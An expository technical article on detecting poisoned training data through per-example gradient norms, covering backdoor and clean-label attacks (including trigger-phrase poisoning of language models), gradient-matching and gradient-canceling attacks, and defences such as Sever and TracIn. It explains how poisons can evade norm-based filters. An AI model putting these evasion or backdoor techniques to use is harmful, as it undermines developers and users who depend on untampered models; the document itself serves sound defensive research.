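# Per-example gradient norms as a signal of poisoned training data

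## Poisoned training data and the gradient of a single example

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The problem has grown with the size of training sets, because developers who need very large amounts of data often take it from unvetted sources.

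One proposed defence examines each training example's gradient, which describes the size and direction of the example's effect on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, reported that the gradients of poisoned examples are larger than those of clean (untampered) ones and point in a different direction. If that held in general, a developer could look for poisoned examples without knowing the attacker's goal.

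### Loss, gradient and update

The loss on an example is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeats this step many times, each time on a small random batch of examples. For a batch of $m$ examples the update is

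$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the size of the step) and $L_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Each term $\nabla L_i$ is a per-example gradient. The update depends only on their average.

A model with two parameters is enough to show what information is lost when per-example gradients are averaged. The parameters are (1, 1), the prediction is the first parameter times the first input plus the second times the second, and the loss is half the squared error. The per-example gradient is then the error multiplied by the input. For the input (3, 4), the model predicts 7. Example A gives this input the label 6, so the error is +1 and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient norm, which is the gradient's length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One step on A alone, with a learning rate of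 0.01, moves the parameters to (0.97, 0.96) and lowers the prediction to 6.75.

Example B has the same input and the label 8. Its error is −1 and its gradient is (−3, −4), which also has norm 5, but a gradient step on B raises the prediction to 7.25. If A and B form a batch, their average gradient is (0, 0) and the parameters don't change.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their norms. The result is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A and B have a cosine similarity of −1. A third example, C, has the same input and a badly wrong label of −3. Its error is 10 and its gradient is (30, 40), which has a norm of 50 and a cosine similarity of 1 with A. Of the three examples, C stands out by its norm and B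 by its direction.

Ordinary training code hides these differences because back-propagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, adds up the per-example gradients and returns only the total. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) demonstrates this with a four-parameter linear model. The software returned two gradients when given two inputs one at a time, but only their sum when given both together. Getting the individual gradients takes extra code and usually some extra computation. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021), for example, maps the gradient function over every example in a batch.

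If only the norms are needed, they can be found with less computation. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows how to recover them for standard networks from quantities that back-propagation already produces. One motive was importance sampling, a training method in which a large gradient norm is a reason to use an example more often. The paper was not concerned with detecting poisoned data.

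### What attackers do, and what they control

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks according to the failure the attacker wants to cause.

An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a widely used spam filter by sending it emails that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The filter trained on these emails as spam, learned to associate ordinary words with spam, and began to block legitimate mail. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made it useless. The emails were conspicuous because of their length. At 2% of the messages, they held roughly seven times as many words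 as all the original mail combined.

A targeted attack makes the model err on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues also built a targeted attack, for which they imagined a company trying to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client. The company sends the client spam full of words the bid is likely to contain, such as the rival's name and products. A well-informed attacker could keep the chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time.

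A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave whenever an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues added images of stop signs bearing a small yellow square to the training data of a traffic-sign detector and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a routine accuracy check would have shown little sign of the backdoor.

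Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

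Anyone who inspected Gu's stop signs would notice the wrong labels, but a clean-label poison has a label that looks correct. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They imperceptibly altered a photograph from one class until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of a chosen test image from the other class. Adding one such photograph, correctly labelled, to the training data made the model misclassify the chosen image in all 1,099 trials and lowered overall accuracy by about 0.2% on average. The conditions favoured the attacker because only the network's last layer was retrained, and it had more adjustable weights than there were training examples. When they retrained every layer of a different network, the attack needed about 50 poisons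 and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

The attacker's powers differ between these cases, but most of the work on gradients assumes someone who can supply data and do nothing else. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, give the practical reason: an outsider can seldom reach an existing training database but can often contribute new entries to it. Such an attacker chooses the content of the poisons and how many to submit. Control over labels varies. The spam attacker writes the body of an email but cannot stop the victim from filing it as spam. (*BadNets* allowed for more, namely a dishonest contractor who runs the training itself.)

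Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, set out a demanding version of these assumptions. Their attacker knows the model's architecture, the training procedure and even the defence, but cannot influence the training run, the initial parameters or the sampling of batches. This limit makes gradients attractive to a defender, because a per-example gradient depends on both the example and the model's current parameters, and the attacker sets only the example. However, the attacker can still train a similar model and make a good guess at the parameters.

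### From a gradient to a removed example

The detection proposal comes down to a short procedure:

1. Compute the gradient of each training example at some setting of the parameters, and reduce it to a single score.
2. Choose a threshold.
3. Remove every example whose score exceeds the threshold.
4. Retrain the model on what remains or, if training is already under way, continue without the removed examples.

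The simplest score is the gradient norm. A more elaborate one comes from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, who reasoned that outliers can shift a model's parameters substantially only if their gradients are large and also point consistently in one direction. Their algorithm trains a model, computes every example's gradient and subtracts the average gradient from each. It then finds the direction $v$, a vector of length one, along which the resulting vectors vary most. The score of an example with centred gradient $g$ is

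$$(g \cdot v)^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 \cos^2(g, v)$$

so size and direction both enter. A very long gradient at right angles to $v$ scores zero. The algorithm removes some of the highest-scoring examples, using a randomly drawn threshold, then retrains and repeats until it finds nothing more to remove.

Other methods remove examples at a different time. *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for the data used to fine-tune language models, scores every example before training begins. Yang and colleagues look for isolated gradients at intervals during training and drop the examples that produce them. Hong and colleagues limit how much any one example can change the model instead of removing examples, since poisons can closely resemble clean data.

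Whether removal works depends on how the poisons' gradients differ from those of clean examples, and on how many clean examples share the difference. Poisons may or may not have larger gradients, which researchers often express as a magnitude ratio, the typical gradient norm of the poisons divided by that of the clean data. Their gradients may also point in unusual directions even when their norms are ordinary, as with examples A and B above. A real difference in size or direction may still be of little use if too many clean examples share it, because a developer can discard only so much good data. For instance, a magnitude ratio of 2 is compatible with thousands of clean examples having larger gradients than any poison.

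*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) shows that trying to remove poisons can do more harm than leaving them in. Leading defences for regression, where a model predicts a quantity, reject points with a large loss or gradient norm, on the assumption that poisons are outliers. In one illustration, the attacker only capped the poisons' values. The TRIM defence then rejected several genuine points and none of the poisons, and the resulting model was further from the clean model than it would have been with no defence.

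### Measuring a detector

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 examples in a training set are poisoned, and a detector flags 90 of the poisoned examples and 999 (1%) of the clean ones. The detector's recall, the share of poisoned examples that it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

Both figures change with the threshold, so researchers also report measures that cover every threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean example, with 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) reports a near-chance ROC-AUC of 0.509 for a detector based on prediction errors on one simulated task. The detector caught 8% of the poisoned recordings and flagged 6% of the clean ones. The area under the precision-recall curve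 averages precision over all levels of recall. For a detector that guesses at random, it is roughly the share of poisons in the data.

When poisons are rare, ROC-AUC can make a detector look better than it is. The detector in the example above could have a ROC-AUC over 0.95 even though eleven out of twelve of its alarms are false. The language-model case is far more extreme. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training set of the 13-billion-parameter model would contain about 155 million clean documents. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would discard about 155,000 clean documents to catch at most 250 poisons.

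Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the intended misbehaviour appears. Higher recall does not necessarily mean a lower attack success rate. In the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. A detector that found 150 of the 250 would have a recall of only 60% but might well defeat the attack. A detector that found 90% of 5,000 would leave 500, twice as many as were enough in the experiments.

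## What theory says about the size of a poison's gradient

An example has a large gradient when the model's prediction is far from the label, and a small one when the prediction matches it. A poison can therefore have a large gradient early in training and a tiny one at the end. Whether its gradient must still be unusually large at the end depends on how far the attacker wants to move the model from what the clean data support, and on how many poisons contribute to that shift.

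### Prediction error and features

Most neural classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers $\varphi$, its features, and the last layer multiplies these by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce one score per class, $h = W\varphi$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability $p_c$ that the model gives to the labelled class $c$:

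$$L = -\log p_c = -h_c + \log \sum_k e^{h_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to the score $h_j$ gives $p_j - y_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The weight $W_{ji}$ carries feature $\varphi_i$ to score $h_j$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}} = (p_j - y_j)\,\varphi_i, \qquad \nabla_W L = (p-y)\,\varphi^{\top}$$

The gradient is an outer product, a table in which every entry of the prediction error $p-y$ multiplies every feature. Its squared entries add up to the squared norm of the error times the squared norm of the features, so

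$$\lVert \nabla_W L \rVert = \lVert p-y \rVert \cdot \lVert \varphi \rVert$$

In a problem with three classes, an example of the first class might have features (6, 8), which have norm 10. If the model predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the error is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), with a norm of about 0.024, and the gradient norm is about 0.24. If the model predicts (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the error is (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05), with a norm of 1.31, and the gradient norm is 13.1, more than fifty times as large.

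The error norm can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, which it approaches when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one wrong class. A mislabelled poison may start near that limit, but so does any clean example that the model confidently misclassifies. A clean-label poison may start near zero, because the model may already predict its label.

The formula covers only the last layer. For the whole network, the chain rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality show that the gradient norm is at most the norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the scores, times a factor for how strongly the scores respond to the parameters. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses the score gradient alone as a substitute for the full norm because it takes less computation. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) justifies a similar shortcut by arguing that weight initialisation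 and normalisation keep the remaining factors from varying much between examples.

That argument was made for ordinary data, and attacks can weaken it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained image classifiers on data containing one of two backdoor triggers. In the gradient of an attacked input, the first and last layers contributed more than half of the norm but held only 0.04% of the parameters. The trigger determined which of the two layers contributed more. A detector that uses only the last layer's gradient could therefore miss much of an attack's effect.

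### Low loss and small gradients

Computing a loss is much cheaper than computing a gradient, so it would be convenient if the two ranked examples in the same order. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) contains a lemma to that effect for the most common losses. Hammoudeh and Lowd state the conditions for a model with a single output $a$, such as the score of a two-class classifier. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes a loss $\ell$ that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that either always falls as $a$ rises or is symmetric about zero. Under those conditions

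$$\ell(a) < \ell(a') \;\Longrightarrow\; |\ell'(a)| < |\ell'(a')|$$

The proof uses the shape of the loss curve. If a convex loss always decreases, lower losses lie further to the right, where the curve is flatter. A symmetric convex loss gets flatter toward its minimum from both sides. For the logistic loss, $\ell = \log(1+e^{-a})$, the slope has size $1 - e^{-\ell}$, which is about 0.02 at a loss of 0.02 and 0.95 at a loss of 3.

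With more than two classes, an example with a higher loss can have a smaller error norm, as Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 on one training example and puts the remaining 0.60 on a single wrong class. The loss is 0.92 and the error norm is 0.85. On a second training example, the model gives the correct class 0.37 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The loss rises to 0.99, but the error norm falls to 0.66.

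The theorem also concerns the gradient with respect to the output. The norm of the last layer's weight gradient is the error norm multiplied by the feature norm, so ranking examples by it can reverse their order. An example with an error norm of 0.5 and a feature norm of 20 has a last-layer gradient norm of 10, while one with a larger error norm of 0.6 and a feature norm of 10 has a gradient norm of only 6.

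The theorem also has a more basic limit for poison detection, because it relates gradient size to how well the model fits an example, whatever the example's origin. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that networks often learn poisons with especially high confidence, because poisons offer a simple pattern that predicts the label. Such poisons have low losses and, by the theorem's logic, small gradients.

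### Self-influence as a squared norm

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, a method for estimating how much training on one example changes the loss on another. A gradient step on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L_z$. To a first approximation, the loss on a second example $z'$ then falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. TracIn adds up these reductions over the course of training. The practical version works from checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

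$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_i \eta_i \, \nabla L_z(\theta_i) \cdot \nabla L_{z'}(\theta_i)$$

Self-influence is the case in which both examples are the same. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared norm, so

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_i \eta_i \, \lVert \nabla L_z(\theta_i) \rVert^2$$

At a single checkpoint, ranking examples by self-influence is the same as ranking them by gradient norm. Over several checkpoints, squaring the norm gives extra weight to the checkpoints where an example's gradient was largest.

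In the previous section's examples, A has a gradient norm of 5, so at a learning rate of 0.01 its self-influence for one step is 0.25. The actual step lowered A's loss by 0.22, from 0.50 to 0.28, so the approximation is reasonable. C's gradient points the same way as A's and is ten times as long, so its self-influence is a hundred times as large. B has the same self-influence as A, but a step on B raises the loss on A, so B's influence on A is −0.25. Self-influence does not capture this difference in direction.

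Garima and colleagues used self-influence to look for labelling mistakes. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. More than 80% of the changed images fell in the top fifth of the self-influence ranking. Two competing methods placed fewer than half of them there.

Poisons can behave differently from these mislabelled images. Each mislabelled image contradicts many correctly labelled ones, and the model has to memorise it with little help from other examples. Backdoor poisons share a trigger and a label, so a training step on one tends to lower the loss on the others. As the model learns the backdoor, each poison's self-influence can shrink. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the resulting bias in TracIn and similar methods a low-loss penalty, and correct it by scaling every gradient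 to length one.

Gradients are very small once training has converged, and Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone can be noisy. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

### When poisons must have large gradients

Nothing so far rules out a poison with a small gradient. But if the attacker wants training to end at parameters where the clean data's total gradient isn't zero, the poisons' gradients must together cancel it.

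Training settles where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters the attacker wants, $G$ the sum of the clean gradients at $\theta^*$, and $g_1, \dots, g_k$ the gradients of the $k$ poisons there. Then

$$G + \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i = 0$$

The norm of a sum is never greater than the sum of the norms, so $\lVert G \rVert \le \sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert$, and dividing by $k$ gives

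$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert g_i \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert G \rVert}{k}$$

(If the training procedure also penalises large weights, $G$ includes the gradient of that penalty.)

In a hypothetical dataset, 10,000 clean examples have a typical gradient norm of 1, but their gradients largely cancel one another, and the sum has norm 200. For 100 poisons to match that sum, their average gradient norm must be at least 2. With 1,000 poisons, an average of 0.2 is enough, so every poison could have a smaller gradient than the typical clean example. At 200 poisons, or 2% of the clean data, the required average equals the typical clean norm.

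These minimums are enough only if every poison gradient points exactly opposite to $G$. If each had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that opposite direction, the 100 poisons would need an average norm of 4. An attacker who wants short gradients must therefore line them up, which makes them easier to find by direction.

Hong and colleagues expected poison and clean gradients in indiscriminate attacks to have a cosine similarity of −1 and a high magnitude ratio. The argument above supports the high ratio only when the number of poisons is small relative to the clean data's resistance.

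In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) studied the same balance from the attacker's side, asking which parameters an attacker can reach with a given proportion of poisons. For least-squares regression with unrestricted inputs and labels, an attacker can reach essentially any parameters with any number of poisons. A single poison would be enough, but in the example above its gradient would need a norm of 200.

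Classification is harder to manipulate. In logistic regression, a poison can push the parameters further in the direction they already point only if the model already classifies it correctly. Making the poison's input larger increases the push, but it also makes the model more confident, which shrinks the error. The dot product of a poison's gradient with the parameters therefore can't go below about −0.28, whatever the input. If the clean gradients have an average dot product of 0.14 with the parameters the attacker wants, the attacker needs at least half as many poisons as there are clean examples.

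Lu and colleagues turned the balance condition into an attack called Gradient Canceling. It starts with a set of bad parameters and some ordinary training examples, then changes the examples' inputs, but not their labels, until their gradients cancel the clean gradients as nearly as possible. In a small two-dimensional test, the attack reduced a logistic regression model's accuracy from 100% to zero once the proportion of poisons passed the predicted threshold.

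An attacker can do a lot of damage without reaching the threshold. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues chose target parameters that would lower a logistic regression model's accuracy by 71 percentage points from 92%. They estimated that reaching those parameters would take 1.15 poisons for every clean example. Yet poisons amounting to only 3% of the clean data lowered accuracy by about 23 points, and 10% lowered it by 64. In such cases training ends short of the target parameters. The bound applies to the parameters that training reaches, where the clean gradients may have a much smaller sum, so a defender can't use the target to work out how large the poison gradients must be.

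### Targeted attacks and gradient matching

The bound barely constrains targeted attacks. A successful targeted attack leaves the model accurate on almost everything except the chosen input, so the clean gradients at the attacker's parameters are small or nearly cancel. If their sum had norm 2 instead of 200, the 100 poisons would need an average gradient norm of only 0.02. Lu and colleagues note that the condition is trivial when the clean gradient is exactly zero, because copies of clean examples would satisfy it. The same reasoning applies to backdoor attacks that preserve accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

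The poisons must still steer training towards parameters that misclassify the chosen input. The most direct way would be to add that input to the training set with the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter other images so that their gradients resemble the gradient the mislabelled input would have had. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) bases its attack on this idea, which is known as gradient matching.

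Ideally the average poison gradient would equal the target's gradient at every stage of training. Geiping and colleagues considered this infeasible because gradient norms vary so much as training proceeds, and they matched only the direction. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient of the target under the false label, their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot \sum_i g_i}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert \sum_i g_i \rVert}$$

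which is one minus the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the sum of the poison gradients. Multiplying every poison gradient by 0.01 or by 100 leaves $\mathcal{B}$ unchanged. The attacker gains nothing from making the gradients long and pays nothing for keeping them short.

To make the poisons, the attacker takes a network trained on clean data and holds its parameters fixed. The attacker selects some training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for and adds small random changes to their pixels. An optimiser then adjusts these changes over 250 steps to lower $\mathcal{B}$, keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. The attacker runs this process from eight random starts and keeps the best result. Random shifts and crops during the optimisation help the poisons remain effective when developers make similar changes to training images,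 as they often do.

The last-layer formula shows how a harmless-looking image can have a gradient in the required direction. Each gradient is the outer product of an error and a feature vector, so the cosine similarity of two gradients is the cosine similarity of their errors times that of their features. Suppose the attacker wants an image of an otter classified as a dog, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 for dog and 0.98 for otter. Under the false label, this target's error is (−0.98, 0.98). The poison is a correctly labelled photograph of a dog, to which the model gives a probability of 0.98 for dog and 0.02 for otter. Its error is (−0.02, 0.02), which is 49 times shorter than the target's but points in the same direction. If the features of the two images have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their last-layer gradients do too.

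This explains why the attack in *Poison Frogs!*, which matched features instead of gradients, could work when only the last layer was trained. Yang and colleagues also point out that bringing the features closer together aligns the gradients.

An attack with extremely short gradients might fail, even though the matching objective doesn't depend on gradient size. Suppose the clean gradients have a combined component of −20 along the target's gradient, so that training on clean data raises the target's loss under the false label. To reverse this, the poisons need a combined component of more than 20 in the matching direction, or an average of more than 0.2 each for 100 poisons. This is similar to the earlier bound, except that the poisons have to outweigh the clean data in only one direction. Size also matters in the proof by Geiping and colleagues that training on the poisoned data can lower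 the target's false-label loss, because the permitted learning rate depends on the alignment and on the ratio between the norms of the overall training gradient and the target's gradient.

In practice the attack worked with very few poisons. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. A network trained from scratch on the result misclassified the target as intended about 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by up to 16 levels, the success rate was 90%. They optimised the poisons against one fixed set of parameters, but the average batch gradient stayed aligned with the target's gradient throughout training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data.

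For small, narrow networks, however, Geiping and colleagues got a stronger attack by minimising the squared distance between the average poison gradient and the target's gradient, which matches size as well as direction. The target's gradient is likely to be large because the model's prediction disagrees with the false label. If the average poison gradient comes close to it, the poisons' gradient norms must on average be about as large or larger, so a norm-based detector would have a better chance against this version of the attack.

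Lu and colleagues also adapted gradient matching to lower a model's overall accuracy, which it was not designed to do. With poisons equal to 3% of the clean CIFAR-10 data, it lowered an 18-layer network's accuracy by 6 points, compared with 14 for Gradient Canceling. They point out that aligned gradients don't guarantee that training will reach the parameters the attacker wants. An indiscriminate attacker has to overcome the influence of the clean data, and the size of the poisons' gradients matters for that.

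Even within one targeted attack, some poisons matter more than others. Yang and colleagues examined 500 gradient-matching poisons and found that about 8% of them were responsible for the attack's success when the network was trained from scratch. These were not the examples with the highest loss, so ranking by loss would not have singled them out, and ranking by last-layer gradient size probably would not have either.

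### Sever

Sever, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, scores each example by the squared projection of its centred gradient onto $v$, the direction along which the centred gradients vary most. To find $v$, it stacks the centred gradients as the rows of a matrix and computes the matrix's top right singular vector. If the scores add up to less than a set limit, it stops. Otherwise it draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, removes every example whose score reaches the cut-off, refits the model and repeats.

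Sever can find poisons whose gradients have ordinary norms. Suppose a model has 100 parameters and 10,000 clean examples, whose gradients all have norm 1 and point in random directions, and 100 poisons whose gradients also have norm 1 but all point the same way. A filter based on norms cannot separate the two groups. But clean examples have an average squared projection of 1/100 along any direction, while each poison has a squared projection of 1 along the shared direction. The poisons double the total along that direction from about 100 to about 200, so $v$ will lie close to it. A random cut-off would then remove nearly all the poisons and on average about 100 clean examples. With only 10 poisons, the total would rise to about 110, which would be hard to tell from chance variation.

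The same reasoning explains Sever's guarantee. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples shifts the average gradient by $\delta$, those examples must have an average projection of $\delta/\varepsilon$ in the direction of the shift, so they add at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the average squared projection. If clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the poisons can avoid detection only if $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ is not much larger than $\sigma^2$. This limits the shift to roughly $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

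The theorem allows the attacker to inspect the data and replace any fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. It assumes that the variance limit holds for the good examples at every setting of the parameters, and that their average gradient is within $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the true average for the underlying population. With a probability of at least 9/10, Sever then returns parameters at which the true average gradient has a norm of at most

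$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

where $\gamma$ allows for training that stops slightly short of a zero gradient. (The definition is a little different if the parameters are confined to a limited region.) For convex problems, in which there are no misleading local minima, this also limits how far the model's loss can be from the best possible.

The error does not grow with the number of parameters, unlike in many older methods. However, the proof that the assumptions hold requires more examples than parameters, a condition that large neural networks seldom meet. Diakonikolas and colleagues also note that real gradients often vary strongly along a few directions even without an attack, which makes $\sigma$ large and weakens the guarantee.

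The guarantee also provides little protection against targeted attacks. It ensures that the average gradient on clean data is small, but a targeted attack leaves that gradient small anyway, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still misclassify one chosen photograph.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round. They trained a spam filter on 4,137 Enron emails and generated 96 variants of an attack designed to evade common defences. When poisons made up 1% of the data, Sever's worst test error was 7.3%, compared with 3% for a filter trained on clean data. The baseline defences had errors between 13.4% and 20.5%. These baselines included removing the examples with the largest gradient norms, with and without first subtracting the average gradient, so Sever's advantage came from using the gradients'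 direction.

In a second test, on predicting the activity of potential drugs, poisoning 10% of the data raised the mean squared error from 1.23 to 1.42 with Sever and to between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other methods. Most baseline defences did worse than no defence because they removed mainly good data.

In the spam experiments, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5% at 3% poisons. Some of the poisons were correctly classified after the first fit, so their loss and gradient were exactly zero and no gradient-based score could detect them. Once Sever had removed other poisons, the refitted model misclassified these and their scores rose. Two rounds were too few for 6 of the 48 attacks examined at this level, but a third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six.

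Lu and colleagues later tested Sever against Gradient Canceling on MNIST. For logistic regression with 3% poisons, Sever reduced the loss of accuracy from 22.8 to 12.8 points. With 10% poisons, the loss fell only from 63.8 to 59.8 points, and with as many poisons as clean examples, from 67.0 to 65.0. This pattern fits the cancellation bound, since a larger group of poisons can exert the same total force with less from each. The attacker could also weaken the defence by restricting the poisons' pixel values to the range found in clean images. At 3%, this restriction halved the damage from the attack, to 11.3 points, but Sever then recovered only 1.6 points.

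## Measured gradient sizes of poisoned and clean examples during training

Hong and colleagues based their claim that poisons have larger gradients on experiments with FashionMNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. Two years later, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks on poisons whose gradients were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the clean images. The two groups used different poisons and networks, but much of the disagreement comes from their different ways of averaging the measurements.

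### The FashionMNIST experiments

Hong and colleagues made blended poisons by laying a picture of a coat over one of a dress and labelling the result a dress. The more visible the coat was, the more the label contradicted those of the real coats. They made backdoor poisons by pasting a white square into the top left corner of randomly chosen images and labelling them all coats. The squares ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14 pixels, in images of 28 by 28 pixels.

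The first of three experiments trained a linear classifier from scratch to tell dresses from coats, using 10,800 clean pictures and 100 blended ones. The second retrained a small neural network, which had already learned all ten categories, for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with the same 100 blended pictures added. The third retrained that network with backdoor poisons equal to 1% of the training set.

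The blended poisons had larger gradients than the clean images both in training from scratch and in retraining. The gap was wider in retraining because the network already fit the clean images, so their gradients were small. The cosine similarity between poison and clean gradients was negative in both cases. In retraining, it moved closer to −1 as the overlay became more visible.

The backdoor poisons also began with much larger gradients than the clean data, but the difference shrank as the network learned the trigger. Hong and colleagues report that both the magnitude ratio and the cosine similarity had moved closer to zero by the end of retraining, which they describe as the differences shrinking. But equal sizes would give a ratio of 1, so a ratio that approached zero would mean that the poisons had ended up with smaller gradients than the clean data.

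Later in the paper they measured gradients during three complete attacks. Two were indiscriminate attacks on the dress-and-coat classifier, with 40 poisons for every 100 clean pictures. The magnitude ratio averaged 2.527 over ordinary training when the attacker flipped labels at random, and 2.497 for a much stronger attack that optimised its poisons. The third was a targeted attack on a model trained on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer. A single clean-label poison was enough to make the model misclassify the chosen record. The ratio averaged 7.46 over 50 epochs of retraining, though this figure comes from an attack on only one target.

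A table of earlier attacks in the paper also lists the magnitude difference as "High" for nine of them, six indiscriminate and three targeted. Hong and colleagues based these expectations on the FashionMNIST experiments and each attacker's goal. They published measured ratios for only two of the nine.

### The length of an average gradient

To get these ratios, Hong and colleagues averaged the poisons' gradients over an epoch, did the same for the clean examples, and compared the lengths of the two averages. They treated each average as an estimate of an individual gradient. But gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, as those of examples A and B did in the first section.

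Gradients are likely to cancel more among clean examples, which have many different labels and contents, than among poisons that share a purpose. In the earlier hypothetical dataset, 10,000 clean examples had a typical gradient norm of 1, but the sum of their gradients had a norm of only 200, so their average gradient had a norm of 0.02. If 100 poisons each had a gradient norm of 0.2 and their gradients all pointed the same way, their average gradient would also have a norm of 0.2. That is 10 times the norm of the clean average, even though each poison's gradient is a fifth as long as a typical clean one.

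The balance condition from the previous section predicts what this ratio should be once training settles. Let $\bar g_c$ be the average gradient of $n$ clean examples and $\bar g_p$ the average gradient of $k$ poisons. If the loss includes no penalty on large weights, the gradients add up to zero, so

$$n\,\bar g_c + k\,\bar g_p = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \frac{\lVert \bar g_p\rVert}{\lVert \bar g_c\rVert} = \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \cos(\bar g_p,\bar g_c) = -1$$

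The two indiscriminate attacks used 4,320 poisons and 10,800 clean pictures, or 2.5 clean pictures per poison. The measured ratios between the two averages were 2.527 and 2.497.

The match suggests that both figures mainly reflect the proportion of poisons in the data, because the attacks otherwise had little in common. The randomly mislabelled pictures looked like ordinary data and reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2.8%. The optimised poisons were copies of just three images and reduced it by 17.8%. If the magnitude ratio measured how strongly an attack affected the model, the two figures should have differed.

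The same arithmetic applies to any group of training examples. If the gradients of all 15,120 examples sum exactly to zero, the average gradient of 4,320 examples picked at random would be 2.5 times as long as the average gradient of the rest and point in the opposite direction. In a real training run, noise from small batches could hide this, because a random group's gradients would nearly cancel. A length ratio above 1 and a cosine near −1 between two groups are therefore weak evidence that one of them is poisoned.

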